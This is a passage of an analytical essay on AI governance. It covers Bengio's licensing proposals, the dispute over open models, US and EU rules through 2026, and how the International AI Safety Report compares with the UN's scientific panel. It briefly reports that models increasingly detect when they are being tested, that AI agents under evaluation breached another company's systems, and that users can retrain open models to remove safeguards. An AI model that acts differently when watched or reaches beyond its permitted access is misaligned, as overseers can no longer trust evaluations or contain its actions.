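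Bengio shared the concern about concentrated power. A rule that applied only to billion-dollar models would not apply to most start-ups, which could not afford to train one. It would still affect start-ups that wanted to grow, and it would do more harm to anyone building on a model that a larger company had given away.

### Open models

An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, add safeguards and cut off customers. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can no longer do any of this for copies that others run. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its built-in safeguards.

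Bengio only partly accepted the usual argument for open systems, which Chan and Lawless explained in their report, that they let researchers find and fix problems quickly. He told them that after a system's release "anybody can use it and tune it for malicious purposes". He saw an "incompatibility between open source and security" and asked how to deal with it. In Reuters' *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (2023), he said more bluntly that nobody could release such powerful systems openly and still protect the public with the right guardrails.

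Roundtable 2, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came to a similar view of the danger. Participants acknowledged that open models helped transparency and research, but noted that a model with dangerous capabilities was "impossible to withdraw" after its release. They asked for an open discussion of the benefits and risks. Participants in Roundtable 8 also wanted discussion, "but not too heatedly". Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, called at the summit for making AI available to the public "under open source terms".

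The difficulty of withdrawing open models is a serious problem for Bengio's licensing scheme. A government can revoke a company's licence and block further releases, but the copies already on people's computers will keep working. Control over open models therefore depends almost entirely on the decision made before release, which in 2023 was the decision regulators had the least scientific evidence to guide.

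The opposing case appeared the same week in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Amba Kak, as well as Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on AI in society, and Arthur Mensch, whose company, Mistral AI, had joined the testing agreement. Two signatories worked at Mila, Bengio's institute. More than 1,500 people had signed by 7 November, and the list later reached 1,821.

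The signatories admitted that criminals could abuse open models and that badly prepared developers could deploy them. But they wrote that the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They argued that openness would allow independent research, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new companies to compete. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They did not all agree on how developers should manage and release open models, and the statement contains no rule for this.

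Their argument from experience is strongest for ordinary software. When an outsider finds a bug in an open program, the developers publish a correction and most users install it. The argument is weaker for a model that can help someone design a weapon, because a person who wants that help has no reason to install the correction. Pointing out that people abuse closed models too does not answer Roundtable 2, because a company can at least change or switch off a closed model.

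Bengio's argument also has a gap. He showed that open release is irreversible, but not how much harm it adds. If a closed model or a library gives an attacker nearly the same help, banning the open model achieves little and loses the benefits the signatories described. Campaigners took up this point in a second letter in March 2024, which Mozilla also publicised, asking the US government to judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk that openness adds. That is a better test than either "incompatible" or "antidote", the signatories' word for openness, and the answer can change as models become more capable.

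### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to build or release a frontier model. The EU has come closer to Bengio's first steps by requiring registration based on computing power. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model.

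The United States has moved away from compulsory rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer may ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

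This is essentially the Bletchley arrangement, but less of it is public. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that these have little legal force.

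Some states have gone further, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury (2026)). In Congress, several proposals resemble parts of Bengio's scheme:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).
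- Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would create a duty of care, obliging developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

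The Senate draft is closest to what Bengio wanted because it includes a duty of care, which is a common basis for legal liability. But it reverses the burden of proof he wanted, since the government would have to judge a model unsafe and the company could challenge that judgement in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws.

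In November 2024, Champagne launched the Canadian institute Bengio had called for, a year after saying he was looking into the idea. It was the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because a government can set up a research body without requiring anything of companies.

An emergency shutdown order would not stop people from running copies of an open model they had already downloaded. One country also cannot easily keep open models far behind closed ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, R1, that roughly matched the reasoning of o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. With such a short gap, an American licensing requirement could delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, unless China and other countries adopted similar rules.

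## Whether a report could give governments a shared scientific account

Bengio wanted governments to start from the same evidence. The IPCC-like body he backed at Chatham House would cover known harms such as discrimination as well as the larger risks. In the Mila statement, he called a shared scientific account a common basis for "the next steps". His argument assumes that governments disagree partly because they have different information. A report can help with that, but much less when governments have the same information and want different things.

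### The mandate

In its statement of 2 November, the UK government defined the job narrowly. Bengio's team was to summarise research on frontier AI and identify priorities for further work, without recommending policies or producing new material. It had about six months.

The ban on recommendations made it easier for governments as far apart as China and the United States to support the same document. But the report's limited subject left out some questions relevant to policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023, had proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" that could also study how regulation affects innovation and who receives the benefits of AI. Sunak's main reason for waiting to regulate was that early rules might hold back innovation, and Bengio's mandate did not cover that issue.

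The team has kept to the ban on recommendations in every full edition. It also met its first deadline, publishing an interim report on 17 May 2024, a few days before the next summit in Seoul. The report's scope has changed more. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim report took "a broad view on AI safety", from biased output to environmental damage. This partly met Francine Bennett's complaint that the Bletchley agenda was too narrow. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), returned to "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It also stretched the rule against new material by drawing on new forecasts and on four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

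### How the report differs from the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments a much larger part. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Each assessment takes six to seven years. The table compares the IPCC with Bengio's report and with the scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025.

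| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments | The British government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | The UN General Assembly |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers | The chair and writing team | The panel, without UN approval |
| How long it takes | Six to seven years | About six months for the interim report, then roughly a year between full editions | One year |

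The main advantage of the IPCC's procedure is that governments will find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference to take on similar work, counts six IPCC assessments in 37 years and links each closely to high-level climate policy. But approval also lets governments bargain over the wording, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

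The Expert Advisory Panel for Bengio's report gives only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. When officials describe the report as backed by some 30 countries and organisations, they mean that each nominated an adviser. The writers can therefore publish a finding that a government dislikes, but the government can ignore it without contradicting anything it has signed.

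Speed is the better reason for departing from the IPCC model. An assessment commissioned at Bletchley on the IPCC's timetable would appear in late 2029 or 2030. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, METR's estimate for the best public models was up to 27 hours. METR's bar for success is lower than "reliably", so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a minister who relied on the February figure would have been badly out of date by the autumn. The team had already tried to keep up by publishing two short updates between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

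### The chair's independence

The British government had asked Bengio to produce a neutral summary of the science, although he publicly supported a pause in AI development and licences for AI companies.

The 2026 edition has the usual safeguard of a team with mixed views. Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser, although both had argued in 2023 that licensing could make AI risks worse. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, were also senior advisers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed a draft. LeCun is not listed as a contributor, though Meta was one of the companies that sent comments.

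This protects the report less than the list of names suggests, since the chair had authority over the scope and over the choice of writers and senior advisers, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentator's essay on Bengio's public roles. The findings are better evidence that the report was not used to frighten ministers, because someone with that aim would have played down two of them. In his summary of the interim report, Bengio said that AI progress could "plateau at any moment", and the 2026 edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control.

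The choice of subjects is more open to question. Narrowing the 2026 edition to frontier risks gave more prominence to the dangers that worry Bengio most, though he attributed the change to extensive consultation and to the UN panel's wider remit. He also went beyond summary when he described the interim report on his website, listing as one of its "takeaways" that society should use its power to shape AI "as soon as possible". He was entitled to that opinion, but a reader could easily mistake it for one of the report's findings.

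Kahl is mainly concerned about money and overlapping roles. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, partly because of Bengio's position as chair. The report needed researchers and writers who answered to him, and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but a minister did not tell the House of Lords whether they would publish even a summary of that assessment.

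LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, also received a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. The government told the Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist", and nothing he reports suggests that anyone altered a finding. But the report depends heavily on Britain, even though it is supposed to belong to many countries. The AI Security Institute also provides part of its secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright.

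### Lobbying and a young literature

Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report*, noted that companies and countries with large resource sectors had reportedly pressed the UN to weaken the IPCC's conclusions. Bengio feared similar lobbying over his report but thought his tight timetable could limit it.

That protection was strongest for the interim report. Afterwards the team invited evidence from industry and civil society, and by 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing drafts. A report on their models would be worse without their knowledge, so the team could hardly exclude them. The writers' control over the text is a stronger protection than haste, since they decide which comments to accept. Haste also leaves less time for review, and the Council on Foreign Relations credits the IPCC's long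 cycles with allowing an extensive review of drafts.

The literature was a harder problem. Bengio told Hemmadi that the number of papers on AI safety and governance was rising rapidly, which meant his team had to summarise much new work. The team combined peer-reviewed papers with other influential work for the interim report. The 2026 edition describes its evidence as uneven. The evidence is solid for harms such as AI-generated fraud, but the writers had to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future systems. Companies also keep important information to themselves. A synthesis that sorts this material and shows where it is weak still cannot supply the missing observations.

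### What the editions found

More than 70 people contributed to the interim report of May 2024, including 26 senior advisers and 32 experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. Hemmadi (2024) summarised the technical findings in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. Each year's leading models needed about two and a half times as much data and four times as much computing power as the previous year's, and used that power up to three times as efficiently. No existing test offered "quantitative safety guarantees", and developers did not always give independent auditors enough access.

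According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the contributors disagreed on whether larger models had brought AI closer to reasoning, and on the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. They broadly agreed that governments and society needed to understand the technology better. This was a limited consensus, but setting out the competing views gave ministers a reason to distrust anyone who claimed certainty about either catastrophe or safety.

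The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). It kept the interim version's broad scope and warned that AI could worsen the manipulation of public opinion, biological and chemical attacks, environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy.

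The second full edition, published in February 2026, had more evidence from outside the laboratory. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become more likely to detect when someone was testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

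Over 100 experts contributed to this edition, and again they "differ on some points". The writers mostly described each side's view or left the question open. Some economists expected new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expected automation to reduce employment and wages, and the writers did not say which view was right. They also did not judge whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and the OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to faster progress. Each section lists gaps in the evidence, which is more useful to a research funder than to a minister who has to decide this year.

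The United States declined to sign the 2026 edition, although its Commerce Department had been named in the 2025 report and American officials had commented on drafts of the new one. The advisory panel still has members from 29 countries, the same number as in the British statement of 2023, because New Zealand has joined. China has stayed. Although the total is unchanged, the American absence matters because most of the leading developers are American companies. Bengio said that wider agreement would be better, but he was positive about the project. He wrote in his foreword that working with so many experts had left him "hopeful", and he thought the debate had matured since 2023, when opinion and theory had driven it.

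### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has its own version of the body Bengio supported at Chatham House. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, and more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States strongly objecting, according to AP (2026). The United States had already opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives at a Security Council debate the previous September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. On 3 March the members elected Bengio co-chair alongside the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

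Duplication was a fair concern even in 2023, when the UN already had an advisory body on AI. Bengio replied then that existing international initiatives did not cover safety. The UN now says its panel is the first global scientific body devoted to AI and, unlike "one-off reports", provides continuing assessments. But "one-off" is a poor description of Bengio's series, which has had two full editions. The difference in scope is a more convincing answer. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects in the panel's first report, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety, while Bengio's team now concentrates on frontier AI.

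The division is already less clear. The panel chose loss of control for its first thematic brief, which it published in September after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached another company's systems (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Bengio has led both bodies, so governments should not treat any similar conclusions they reach about such risks as two independent confirmations. His last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal.

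The UN panel has also faced arguments about its independence. During the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University (2026) objected that the preliminary report did not make clear how the panel secures its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

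Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, so policies based on the report will overlook their responsibility. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would not resolve it. The objection applies to any attempt at a shared account, because experts have to define their subject before they can review the evidence, and the definition affects whom readers hold responsible.

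### Agreement on evidence and on policy

People can accept the same evidence and still want different laws. The 2026 edition recognises both the benefits of open models and the dangers of releasing them. Bengio and the signatories of Mozilla's 2023 statement could accept nearly all of its findings on the subject, but they would still disagree about whether a government should restrict a particular release because they weigh the benefits and dangers differently.

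The two ministers' forewords to the same edition are a small example of this. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote that a shared understanding would build trust and help people adopt the technology. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for responsible openness and fair access to computing power and data. Neither disputed the findings or mentioned anything like Bengio's licence.

The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Sunak and Bengio disagreed over the same dilemma in 2023. More evidence can narrow that disagreement by making one of the two errors look more likely, but it cannot determine how much of one error a government should risk to avoid the other. The report cannot offer an answer either, because it is barred from making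 recommendations.

It is harder to tell whether the report has changed any policy. The best evidence would be a law, or an official explanation of one, that cites a specific finding as its reason. A draft rule that officials rewrote after an edition came out would also be some evidence. A practical check is whether governments have acted on the finding that models increasingly recognise tests. A government that accepted this finding should rely less on testing before release and more on monitoring afterwards.

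The EU's AI Act became law after the summit, but it was already in draft when Sunak appointed Bengio, so the timing does little to show that his report influenced it. Brookings describes the July gathering of all 193 UN member states in Geneva as "informed by" the UN panel's first report, but this is also weak evidence of influence, because governments can discuss a report and then do what they had already planned.

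Some governments have become less cautious about AI as the evidence has grown. President Trump revoked his predecessor's testing and reporting requirements in January 2025, the month the report's first full edition appeared. According to Lawfare, the G7 group of rich democracies now says less about AI safety and more about prosperity. The report may still have made individual governments more cautious than they would otherwise have been, but showing that would require records of how their officials reached particular decisions.
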